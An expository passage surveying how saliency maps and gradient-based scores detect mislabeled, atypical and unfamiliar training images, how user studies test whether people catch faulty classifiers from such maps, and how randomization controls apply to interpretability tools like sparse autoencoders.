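The comparison favors some methods. The expert in CFKD was a network trained on balanced data, which an ordinary user wouldn't have, though a pathologist could take its place. Reweighting had only 32 images in every dataset except the follicle one. The other four methods received correct labels for the spurious feature, so someone had already identified it. CFKD can start without that information, provided that the expert recognizes when an edit leaves the true class unchanged.

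## Finding outliers: mislabeled, atypical and unfamiliar examples

A spurious feature usually appears in many images, so a user has many chances to notice it. An outlier may be one image in a million. It may have the wrong label, show its subject from an odd angle, or come from a different source than the training data, like a photograph of a cat that reaches a network for reading digits. Nobody can look through a million saliency maps to find it. The user needs a detector, which gives every example $x$ a single number $s(x)$ and flags the example if that number reaches a threshold $\tau$:

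$$\text{flag } x \quad\text{if}\quad s(x)\ge\tau$$

A saliency map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, one per pixel. They show where the important pixels are, but not whether the image as a whole is unusual. Adding them up does not always give a useful score. With integrated gradients, the sum equals the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a baseline (a property called completeness), so a detector might as well use the output itself. A useful score has to come from some other property of the map, such as how much it changes during training.

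### Maps of mislabeled images

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 percent of their training images of birds and dogs and trained a small convolutional network on them. They compared its saliency maps for mislabeled images with maps for the same images from a network trained on the correct labels. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including those that pass the weight randomization check. Someone who sees only the map for a mislabeled image is therefore unlikely to notice that the label is wrong.

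This result probably reflects the task more than the methods. Suppose a network has memorized the label "dog" for a picture of a bird. It still has to recognize the picture to give that label, and the bird is probably the most distinctive thing in it. A correct map may therefore be bright on the bird whether the label is right or wrong.

The network's predictions would have been more useful. Its accuracy on the training images was about 93 percent. If that was measured against the labels as given, including the flipped ones, the network disagreed with about 600 of the 8,600 labels, probably including many of the 860 flipped ones. Listing these disagreements is a crude way to find mislabeled images without saliency maps.

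### Maps of unfamiliar images

To test unfamiliar inputs, Adebayo and colleagues computed saliency maps for pictures of clothes from Fashion MNIST. They used a network trained on such pictures and networks trained on other data, including MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs. The table shows how similar the maps from the MNIST and ImageNet networks were to those from the Fashion MNIST network, averaged over 190 pictures.

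| Method | SSIM, MNIST network | Rank correlation, MNIST network | SSIM, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
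| Deconvnet | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

SSIM matters when a person inspects the maps, because it estimates how similar they look. The gradient maps from the network trained only on digits had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from the right network, and the guided backpropagation maps had an SSIM of 0.81. A person could mistake either kind of map from the digit network for a normal explanation of a shirt.

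An algorithm that compares the order of the pixels would get a different result. For the gradient, the rank correlation was about zero, so the algorithm could easily tell the two maps apart. For guided backpropagation it was 0.51, meaning much of the order was the same, but it was only 0.08 on a third network, trained on birds and dogs, so the overlap depends heavily on the network.

The zero correlations come partly from the signs of the values in the SmoothGrad maps. Squaring the maps removes the signs, which raised the rank correlation from 0.00 to 0.37 for the MNIST network. The maps from the two networks partly agreed on which pixels matter, but not on whether those pixels raise or lower the score. Squaring made no difference for the ImageNet network.

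None of these figures measures detection, because the test keeps the image fixed and changes the network. A user who wants to know which images don't belong has only one network, and so has no map from the right network to compare with. The test also lacks a baseline from two networks trained on Fashion MNIST with different random starting weights. A direct test gives familiar and unfamiliar images to the same network and measures how well a score separates them, for instance by the AUROC. Researchers have tested several gradient-based scores this way.

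### Gradients that keep changing during training

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, turned saliency maps into one number per image. They saved the network at $K$ checkpoints during training and computed a plain gradient map $S_t$ at each of them. With $\mu_i$ as the average gradient of pixel $i$ over the checkpoints and $N$ as the number of pixels, the score is

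$$\text{VoG}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i,\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_{t,i}-\mu_i)^2$$

If a pixel has a gradient of 0.2 at all three checkpoints, $v_i$ is zero. If its gradients are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.1, the squared differences from it add up to 0.32, and $v_i$ is about 0.18. Because some classes vary more than others, Agarwal and colleagues then measured each image's score relative to the mean and standard deviation of its class. They expected high scores for difficult images, which keep causing large updates late in training.

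The score works well for finding atypical examples. ImageNet pictures with high scores often had cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden objects or unusual angles, while those with low scores mostly showed the object in the center against a plain background. The networks also misclassified high-scoring test images more often. The last three checkpoints were enough for a stable ranking.

For wrong labels, the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a network until it fitted all of them. The average score was 0.85 for images with shuffled labels and 0.62 for the rest, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. But the standard deviations were 0.75 and 0.54. If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC is only

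$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.85-0.62}{\sqrt{0.75^2+0.54^2}}\right)\approx 0.60$$

The same calculation gives 0.63 for CIFAR-100. With 50,000 images, even a small difference is statistically significant. The shuffled group's wider spread may put more of its images at the very top of the ranking, but overall the two groups overlap heavily.

Results for unfamiliar images were mixed. On digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, the score had an average AUROC of 0.85. A simple Gaussian model of the data reached 0.81, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce familiar images and fails on others, reached 0.90. Agarwal and colleagues also tried photographs that other researchers chose because they fool ImageNet classifiers. The score was hardly better than chance on these, with 30 percent in the top quarter of scores and 24 percent in the bottom quarter.

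### Gradient norms

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed a score called GradNorm. It measures how strongly the weights of the last layer would react if someone began to train the network to give all classes the same probability. The reaction is strong if the network is confident, as it usually is on familiar images, so this detector flags images with low scores. These are gradients for weights rather than pixels, so GradNorm is not a saliency method. For $C$ classes with probabilities $p_c$, and features $h_i$ that enter the last layer, Huang and colleagues showed that the score is

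$$s(x)=\frac{1}{C}\Big(\sum_i|h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{C}|1-C\,p_c|\Big)$$

In an example with three classes, a familiar image has features that add up to 4 and probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The second sum is 1.7 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 3.4, so the score is 4 × 3.4 / 3, or about 4.5. An unfamiliar image has features that add up to 2.5 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its second sum is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.0, so its score is 2.5 × 1.0 / 3, or about 0.8.

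The formula contains no gradient and needs only an ordinary forward pass. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, therefore asked whether the gradient contributes anything. They tested all six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, with one dataset as the familiar data and another as the unfamiliar data. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.906, but its second factor, which uses only the probabilities, reached 0.935. In the ImageNet experiments of Huang and colleagues, the product scored 0.863, higher than the features (0.747) or the probabilities (0.817) alone. Combining the two factors can help, but it doesn't require computing any gradients.

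### Abnormal attribution patterns

The detectors in *GAIA* (2023) are closer to saliency methods because they use the gradients with respect to a network's feature maps, as Grad-CAM does. One version, GAIA-Z, calculates the fraction of gradients in each feature map that are nonzero, which tends to be higher for unfamiliar images. It then combines these fractions by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The other version, GAIA-A, starts from the average gradient of each feature map, which Grad-CAM uses as that map's importance weight.

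Distance-based detectors, by contrast, compare an image's features $h$ with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $h$ is from the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ adjusting for how much the features normally vary. A nearest-neighbor detector uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training image, whose features are $h_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c),\qquad s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert h-h_{(k)}\rVert$$

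Density methods instead fit a probability model to the training data and score each image by $s(x)=-\log p(x)$, so improbable images get high scores. Huang and colleagues caution that deep generative models sometimes assign high probability to unfamiliar images.

*GAIA* compared many such scores in 2023 on one network trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for photographs of places and close-ups of textures, and the average over four sets of unfamiliar images.

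| Score | Based on | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Output | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.793 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 0.645 | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Nearest neighbors | Features | 0.749 | 0.972 | 0.846 |
| ASH, which removes most late activations | Features | 0.896 | 0.954 | 0.934 |
| GradNorm | Output and features | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.863 |
| GAIA-Z | Feature-map gradients | 0.812 | 0.979 | 0.869 |
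| GAIA-A | Feature-map gradients | 0.889 | 0.927 | 0.919 |

Attribution gradients contained usable information about unfamiliar images, but ASH, which doesn't use them, did slightly better. A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors. If the user sets the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images pass, GAIA-A also passes 37 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

The part of GAIA-A that most resembles Grad-CAM, which averages gradients for the predicted class only, scored 0.781 on its own, slightly below the 0.793 from using the highest class probability. Including all classes and dividing the gradients of the inner layers by those at the output raised the score to 0.919.

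*GAIA* reports that the approach does worse on vision transformers and attributes this to how these networks encode position. Another likely reason is that many transformers do not use ReLU, so their gradients are rarely exactly zero and counting zeros reveals little. GAIA-Z's performance also varied between datasets. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.97 on house numbers but only 0.73 on small ImageNet pictures, where detecting outliers by the highest class probability scored 0.78.

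### Did anyone run a randomization check on these scores?

The papers on variance of gradients, GradNorm and GAIA describe no weight or label randomization check among their main experiments. Agarwal and colleagues, who proposed variance of gradients, shuffled some labels, but they did so to compare images within one network, not two networks. They found that high-scoring images had lower error rates than the rest early in training and higher error rates late in training, which is indirect evidence that the score depends on the learned weights.

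A useful check would replace the trained weights with random ones and measure the AUROC again. If the AUROC stays as high, the score probably depends on simple properties of the images, such as brightness. The detector could still work for those images, but one that uses no network might work as well with less compute. A failed check would not determine whether the detector is useful, because planting outliers is a direct way to measure how often it is right.

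These detectors all use ordinary gradients for saliency, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether guided backpropagation maps could yield a good outlier score.

### Scores for wrong labels

For wrong labels, a user can compare the label with the network's prediction. With $p_y$ as the probability the network gives to the label $y$, and $z_k$ as its raw score for class $k$, two common measures are

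$$s_{\text{loss}}=-\log p_y,\qquad s_{\text{margin}}=\max_{k\neq y}z_k-z_y$$

Confident learning adds a separate threshold $t_k$ for each class $k$, equal to the average probability of class $k$ among the images labeled $k$. It usually trains several networks, each on a different part of the data, so that every image gets its probabilities from a network that has not trained on it. If an image's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, confident learning assigns the image to that class, or to the most probable one if several qualify. It flags the image if the assigned class differs from the label.

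Influence functions estimate how a training example $z$ affects the loss $\ell$ on another example $z'$. Up to a constant factor, they approximate how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if $z$ were missing from the training set. TracIn follows training instead and adds up the products of the gradients at saved checkpoints $\theta_t$, weighted by the learning rates $\eta_t$:

$$I(z,z')=\nabla\ell(z')^{T}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z),\qquad \text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_t\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)$$

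The gradients here are taken with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. To find wrong labels, a user sets $z'=z$ and gets the self-influence, which measures how much an example affects its own loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabeled examples score high because a network can fit a wrong label only by adapting to that example, while other examples support the prediction for a correctly labeled image. The gradient cosine that Bacha and George used to trace errors to training images does not work here, because the cosine between a vector and itself is always 1.

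Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes, and a picture of a dog has the label "cat". For simplicity, we use only the gradient of the last layer. Its squared length is $\lVert p-e_y\rVert^2\lVert h\rVert^2$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the label and 0 for the other classes. We set $\lVert h\rVert^2=4$.

| | Early in training, label "cat" | Early in training, if the label were "dog" | End of training, label "cat" |
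|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for cat, dog, fox | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.98, 0.018, 0.002 |
| Loss | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Margin | 2.89 | −2.89 | −4.00 |
| Squared gradient | 6.86 | 0.06 | 0.003 |

Early in training, the wrong label shows up in all three scores. By the end, the network has memorized the label, and the scores look normal. TracIn still captures the early disagreement because it sums over checkpoints. With a learning rate of 0.1 at both checkpoints, the picture's TracIn score is 0.1 · (6.86 + 0.003), or about 0.69, while with the correct label it would have been about 0.006. Confident learning avoids the problem by using a network that never trained on the picture. If that network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 and the threshold for dogs is 0.80, the method flags the picture.

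In a small test of self-influence in their 2020 study on saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues report that, for 50 examples, they had to check an average of 11 percent of the training set. If this figure is the average position of the mislabeled images in the ranking, a random order would give 50 percent and a perfect ranking about 5 percent. They tested self-influence and the maps differently, but only self-influence produced a list that someone could work through.

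### How the label checkers compare in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons of influence methods usually add random label errors to a small dataset. *Integrated Influence* (2025) mislabeled 10 percent of the images in samples of 1,000 from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all the methods had similar AUROCs. *f-INE* (2025) used MNIST with 20 percent of the labels wrong. Its new method performed almost the same as TracIn, but on average it did about 4 percent better than influence functions and 14 percent better than TRAK, another attribution method, so the choice of method can matter even for random errors.

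Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared simpler scores on photographs and tabular data, with planted and real errors. They let each method select as many examples as there were wrong labels and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. If 1,000 labels are wrong and 800 of the 1,000 selected examples are among them, the share missed is 0.2. No method won everywhere, but the most reliable one averaged the class probabilities over all $E$ passes through the training data and then computed the margin:

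$$\bar p_k=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{t=1}^{E}p_k^{[t]},\qquad s=\max_{k\neq y}\log\bar p_k-\log\bar p_y$$

For the mislabeled dog, averaging the early and final probabilities gives 0.515 for "cat" and 0.459 for "dog", a score of about −0.1. A correctly labeled picture with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.98 for its class would score about −3.4 if the remaining probability is split evenly between the other classes. The early disagreement therefore still separates the two pictures. Pickler and colleagues also found that training separate networks for held-out predictions, as confident learning does, did not help most of the other methods.

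Often a user receives only the finished network, without checkpoints, which can make wrong labels harder to find. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabeled about 40 percent of the images. After two passes through the data, the loss separated wrong from right labels with an AUROC of 0.98. After 40 passes, the network had memorized nearly all the wrong labels, and the AUROC was 0.76. The share of images on which the network disagreed with the label fell from 39.5 percent, almost exactly the true error rate, to 0.6 percent.

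Their own method, the label swap, finds wrong labels in the finished network. Fitting a label makes the gradient $g$ of its example smaller but leaves much of its pattern intact, so Li and colleagues divide by the total size:

$$q=\frac{|g|}{\sum_j|g_j|}$$

In the example with the dog, the differences between the output probabilities and the label are −0.95, 0.90 and 0.05 early in training, and −0.02, 0.018 and 0.002 at the end. Dividing each set by the sum of its absolute values gives −0.50, 0.47 and 0.03 early in training, and −0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 at the end. The two patterns are almost the same, although the gradient at the end is about fifty times smaller.

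Li and colleagues compute $q$ from weights in the last four blocks of the network and average it over all images with the same label. For each image, they find the other class whose average $q$ is most similar to the image's own, then recompute the image's $q$ with that class as the label. They flag the image if the new $q$ fits the new class better than the original $q$ fitted the original class. The rule needs no threshold because it compares two numbers for the same image.

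The table shows the average AUROC over 22 combinations of network and dataset, after the networks had fitted their wrong labels.

| Score | Requires | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Label swap | Final network | 0.949 |
| TracIn | Checkpoints from training | 0.935 |
| Margin between class averages of the features | Final network | 0.888 |
| Loss | Final network | 0.838 |
| Gradient norm | Final network | 0.830 |
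| Self-influence | Final network | 0.827 |
| Vote of the ten nearest neighbors | Final network | 0.733 |

Self-influence from the final network was no better than the loss, while TracIn, which sums self-influence over checkpoints, was nearly level with the label swap. On the 11 combinations with a vision transformer, confident learning reached 0.969 and the label swap 0.958, but the difference was not statistically significant. Confident learning took about 23 minutes because it had to train four more networks. The label swap took 14 seconds, and 94 percent of the images it flagged had wrong labels, compared with 85 percent for confident learning.

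When Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the networks, test accuracy rose in all 22 cases, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed it by less than two points.

Dropping the sign of the gradient was important for the label swap, because keeping it lowered the AUROC on the noisiest human labels from 0.965 to 0.765. In saliency maps, however, dropping the signs often hides the effect of randomization.

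### Errors that remain hard to find

People tend to confuse similar things, and such mistakes are harder to detect than random ones. On CIFAR-100, the label swap found 54 percent of the human errors that confused classes from different groups, but only 28 percent of those that confused classes within the same group. For text classifiers, the label swap's average AUROC was 0.72, still well above the 0.53 to 0.58 of the other scores that use only the final network.

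How well label-error detectors work also depends on the task. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested them on object detection data, where an annotator may have left out a box or drawn it in the wrong place. All of the detectors had trouble with real errors, in contrast to earlier results with artificial ones. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that success also depends crucially on the network that supplies the scores. Users should therefore check a random sample of labels by hand before relying on the ranking.

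### Explaining why a detector flagged an example

Saliency maps may be more useful after a detector has flagged an image, when someone wants to know what was unusual about it. The map then has to explain the outlier score $s(x)$ instead of a class score. For some detectors this is easy. Suppose a detector measures the squared distance between an X-ray and the average $\mu$ of normal X-rays:

$$s(x)=\sum_i(x_i-\mu_i)^2$$

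Each term is exactly what one pixel adds to the score. If the terms add up to 0.64 over a hospital tag, 0.05 over the lungs and 0.01 elsewhere, the tag accounts for 91 percent of the score. The patient may have a rare disease, in which case the X-ray should be flagged, but the detector would have flagged it for the wrong reason. It might miss the same disease on an X-ray without the tag.

If the detector uses a neural network, the user can take the gradient of its score $s$ with respect to the pixels, or cover a region with typical content and recompute $s$. Guided backpropagation is risky because it could trace the outlines of the image regardless of what made the score high. Covering the tag and recomputing $s$ is a more direct test.

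Incidental features affect outlier scores. When Agarwal and colleagues computed the variance of gradients from the first few passes through the training data, the apples with the lowest scores were disproportionately red. A detector based on that score would be more likely to flag a green apple, although nothing is wrong with it.

The results on ImageNet suggest a similar problem with texture. The nearest-neighbor detector had an AUROC of 0.97 for close-ups of textures but only 0.75 for photographs of places, and GAIA-Z had 0.98 and 0.81. These detectors may respond more to surface patterns than to what a picture shows, but the gap may also arise because photographs of places resemble ImageNet pictures more than close-ups of textures do.

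Some tests can't reveal such a dependence. MNIST consists of white digits on black, so a detector could separate it from color photographs by average color, without using the shapes in the images. Scoring the images by average color alone is therefore a useful control. If this works as well as the detector, a high AUROC is not evidence that the detector responds to the content of the images.

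## Whether people catch faults by looking at maps

Most of the experiments so far used a program to compare saliency maps. In practice, the person debugging a model usually ends by looking at a few maps and deciding whether to trust it. That person also sees the image and the predicted label, and a wrong label can reveal a fault without any map. A user study therefore has to distinguish between what people learn from the map and what they learn from the label.

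### Quality testers for a dog classifier

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people from a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 percent had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and saliency maps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

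The models were ResNet-50 networks trained to recognize ten breeds. There were five conditions:

- a normal model
- a model whose last layer had random weights
- a model trained on completely random labels
- a model trained on pictures in which every breed had its own background, such as sand dunes for Newfoundlands
- a normal model tested on breeds it had never learned

The table gives the median ratings for three of these conditions, with the mean in brackets where the paper reports one.

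| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Random labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

One mean and median in the last row can't both be right, because a median of 2 means at least half of the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean can't be below 1.5. The medians for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were probably swapped. Either way, participants clearly rejected the model.

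Participants also rejected the model with the random last layer and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, they relied mainly on the predicted labels. This was sensible, because a network trained on random labels gets only about one breed in ten right, and anyone who knows the breeds will notice the errors. We therefore learn little from these conditions about whether the maps would have helped. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on labels in a task they know less about.

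The model with spurious backgrounds is the more informative case, because its predictions look right as long as each dog appears against its usual background. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated this model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower on average than the normal model, and most said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal model. Suspicion about the odd backgrounds the dogs were pasted onto may explain part of the lower ratings, but not all, because the backgrounds were just as odd with integrated gradients.

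Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models from the maps, because some still recommended the model with spurious backgrounds. That conclusion seems too harsh for the gradient and SmoothGrad maps. But the study had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed.

### Told or not told what to look for

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added such a group. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before. They again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5, but only half the participants were told that the model might rely on spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the results of a concept test (TCAV), the training images that most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

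| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw only the spurious model's plausible predictions, with no explanation, recommended it whether or not they had been warned. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating to 3, so participants were undecided about recommending the model. Among those who had been warned, ratings with SmoothGrad maps did not differ statistically significantly from ratings without explanations.

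Only participants who both knew about possible spurious features and saw concept tests rejected the faulty model. This makes sense because a concept test gives a score for the suspected feature, while someone reading a saliency map has to judge whether a bright area is bright enough to worry about.

The advantage of concept tests is smaller than it sounds. Warned participants gave the normal model a median rating one point higher than the spurious one, both with concept tests (3 and 2) and with SmoothGrad (4 and 3). These medians suggest that concept tests led people to rate both models lower but did not help them tell the models apart any better than SmoothGrad did, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure.

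Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and reads these two more favorably, as evidence that the maps made people less willing to recommend a biased model and more willing to recommend a normal one. The SmoothGrad figures from 2022 partly support this reading. Whether such a shift is good enough depends on what the tester does next. A rating of 3 may be enough to prompt a direct test of the suspected feature, but it would not stop the model from being sold.

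### When the map shows what people expect

Neither study showed participants guided backpropagation. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues deliberately chose from the methods that had done better in randomization tests, and in 2022 they included guided backpropagation only in the measurements. These studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about failing methods.

The main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Participants in the 2020 study often judged a map by whether it highlighted what they expected. For the normal model, 30 percent of those shown gradient maps and 40 percent of those shown SmoothGrad maps gave this as their reason. A method that outlines the dog regardless of what the model has learned would always meet this expectation.

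Bayes' rule shows how far such a map can mislead. If $O$ means that the map outlines the dog, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{healthy}\mid O)}{\Pr(\text{faulty}\mid O)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{healthy})}{\Pr(\text{faulty})}\cdot\frac{\Pr(O\mid\text{healthy})}{\Pr(O\mid\text{faulty})}$$

Suppose that 80 percent of models are healthy, and that a tester expects the saliency map to outline the dog for 90 percent of healthy models but only 30 percent of faulty ones. After seeing an outline, the tester will be 92 percent sure that the model is healthy. If the method actually outlines the dog for 85 percent of faulty models, the tester should be only 81 percent sure, which is barely more than before seeing the map.

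Guided backpropagation can be more informative than this. Its maps responded to spurious backgrounds and hospital tags in the 2020 and 2022 measurements. They are most likely to be uninformative when the image doesn't contain the spurious feature, because then they can outline only the expected object.

Methods that pass the sanity checks carry a similar risk. Clark and colleagues note that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out visually from the tissue around them. A map that highlights whatever stands out will mark them and look right for the wrong reason. Researchers can make the same mistake when they evaluate methods. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) describes comparing maps with human expectations as a typical flaw.

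Even experienced people may miss faults. Müller describes interviews in which professional developers found an apparent problem in a few examples and then stopped looking for others.

### Guided backpropagation in front of users

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, the standard example of a method that fails sanity checks, with a separate group of participants for each. The analysis included 166 people, nearly all with a degree in information or communication technology. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images from one ImageNet class, each with its saliency map. They then estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified images from that class correctly, and predicted which of six further images it would get right.

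| Method | Average error of the accuracy estimate | Wrong predictions about single images | Trust in the maps (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 3.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 3.34 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 3.41 |

Guided backpropagation was slightly worse than Grad-CAM for estimating accuracy, and this difference was statistically significant, but the difference for predictions about single images was not. Guided backpropagation and LIME did not differ significantly on either task. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its maps being laid over the photograph, while the guided backpropagation maps had no background. Participants trusted all three kinds of map about equally, so they did not notice that one was less helpful.

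The study had no group without maps, so it's possible that none of the methods helped. A ResNet-50 usually classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If that was true of these images, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about 25 percent of the time, less often than any of the three groups.

Guided backpropagation also scored best on four of seven mathematical measures of map quality, including an occlusion test. Kares and colleagues therefore suggest that it may suit safety audits, where a map has to be faithful to the model. This doesn't follow, because a method that does well on occlusion tests can still produce maps that don't reflect damage to the model's upper layers.

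The task also differed from debugging, because participants judged the ordinary strengths and weaknesses of a healthy network with no planted fault to find.

### When maps help and when they mislead

In the studies Müller reviewed, saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to find bugs or biases. Overall, 55 percent of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps found a benefit, 30 percent found harm and 70 percent found no effect. Many studies were counted more than once because their results varied between conditions. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference.

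Müller describes a series of experiments from 2022 in which Colin and colleagues had people learn to predict a classifier's answers. Whether saliency maps helped depended on the task. They helped when the classifier relied on a bias and when it used subtle features to tell similar leaves apart. They did not help people understand why the classifier confused two similar species of fox. Müller suggests this was because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions.

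*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 online participants, some of whom trained with maps that showed whatever stands out in the image and were computed without the classifier. They became worse at predicting the classifier's output than people who had no maps. This is the closest human test of maps that ignore the model, and it suggests that such maps do harm because people assume the maps are informative. Guided backpropagation maps do contain some information about trained networks, so the result may not fully apply to them.

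In *Do explanations expose bias?*, a study of face recognition, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) found that people can prefer the faulty model. They trained one model on balanced data, one on data that showed light-skinned faces only from the front, and one on data that showed dark-skinned faces only from the front. Forty participants each compared LRP maps from the fair model and a biased model in 32 trials. When the bias concerned dark-skinned faces, they chose the fair model 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance. When it concerned light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1 percent of the time. The significance test treated repeated choices by the same person as independent, so the preference for the biased model is less certain than its p-value of 0.005 suggests. The result is relevant to methods that fail sanity checks only if the study used one of the LRP variants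 whose maps lose information about the class.

The most impressive positive result is in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, where three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and read scans about 25 percent faster when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they always read the scans without maps first, so some of the gain could come from seeing the same scans a second time. The study also measured how well doctors find tumors with the help of a good model, not whether they notice that a model is wrong.

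Saliency maps may add little to a model's own confidence when the task is to flag its errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a program instead of a person to look for errors. Adding a saliency score to the model's confidence improved the AUROC by at most 0.011.

Many other user studies measure only which maps people like. In *AIM* (2025), 107 participants preferred the Grad-CAM maps of a new model to those of a standard one in 70.7 percent of comparisons. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether a map gave them enough information and made them trust the prediction. High ratings of this kind are not evidence that people can find faults, since people could easily give them to any map that sharply outlines the expected object.

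A direct test of methods that fail sanity checks would combine the best parts of these designs. Participants would judge normal and spurious models whose predictions are all correct, so they couldn't find the fault by comparing predictions with labels. Separate groups would see guided backpropagation maps, gradient maps, the output of an edge detector or no map. If the maps raised the share of correct judgments from 50 to 60 percent, each group would need to make nearly 400 independent judgments to give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the 5 percent significance level.

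## Checking the replacement tools by the same standard

Alternatives to saliency maps can also produce convincing output for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such cases. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. In the paper's own example, a language model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations can tell positive from negative sentences better than chance.

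The remedy is to run the whole analysis on random networks too. The tester sums up each run in one number, $T$ for the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_m$ for $m$ networks with the same architecture and random weights, and computes

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k: T_k\ge T\}}{m+1}$$

If the trained network scores higher than all of 19 random ones, $p$ is 1/20, or 0.05. What the number measures depends on the tool:

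| Tool | What to compare between trained and random networks | Additional control |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Quality scores of the features it finds | An autoencoder with random parts |
| Training-data attribution | Ranking of the training examples | Ranking from a second trained network |
| Concept test | Sensitivity of the class score to the concept | Random concepts |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing a randomization test a low bar. A tester can make the test stricter by randomizing only one block of layers or by comparing against a checkpoint from early in training.

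### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits another network's activity into many rarely active features. It turns the activations $h$ of one layer into a longer list $z$ and then tries to reconstruct $h$ from it:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

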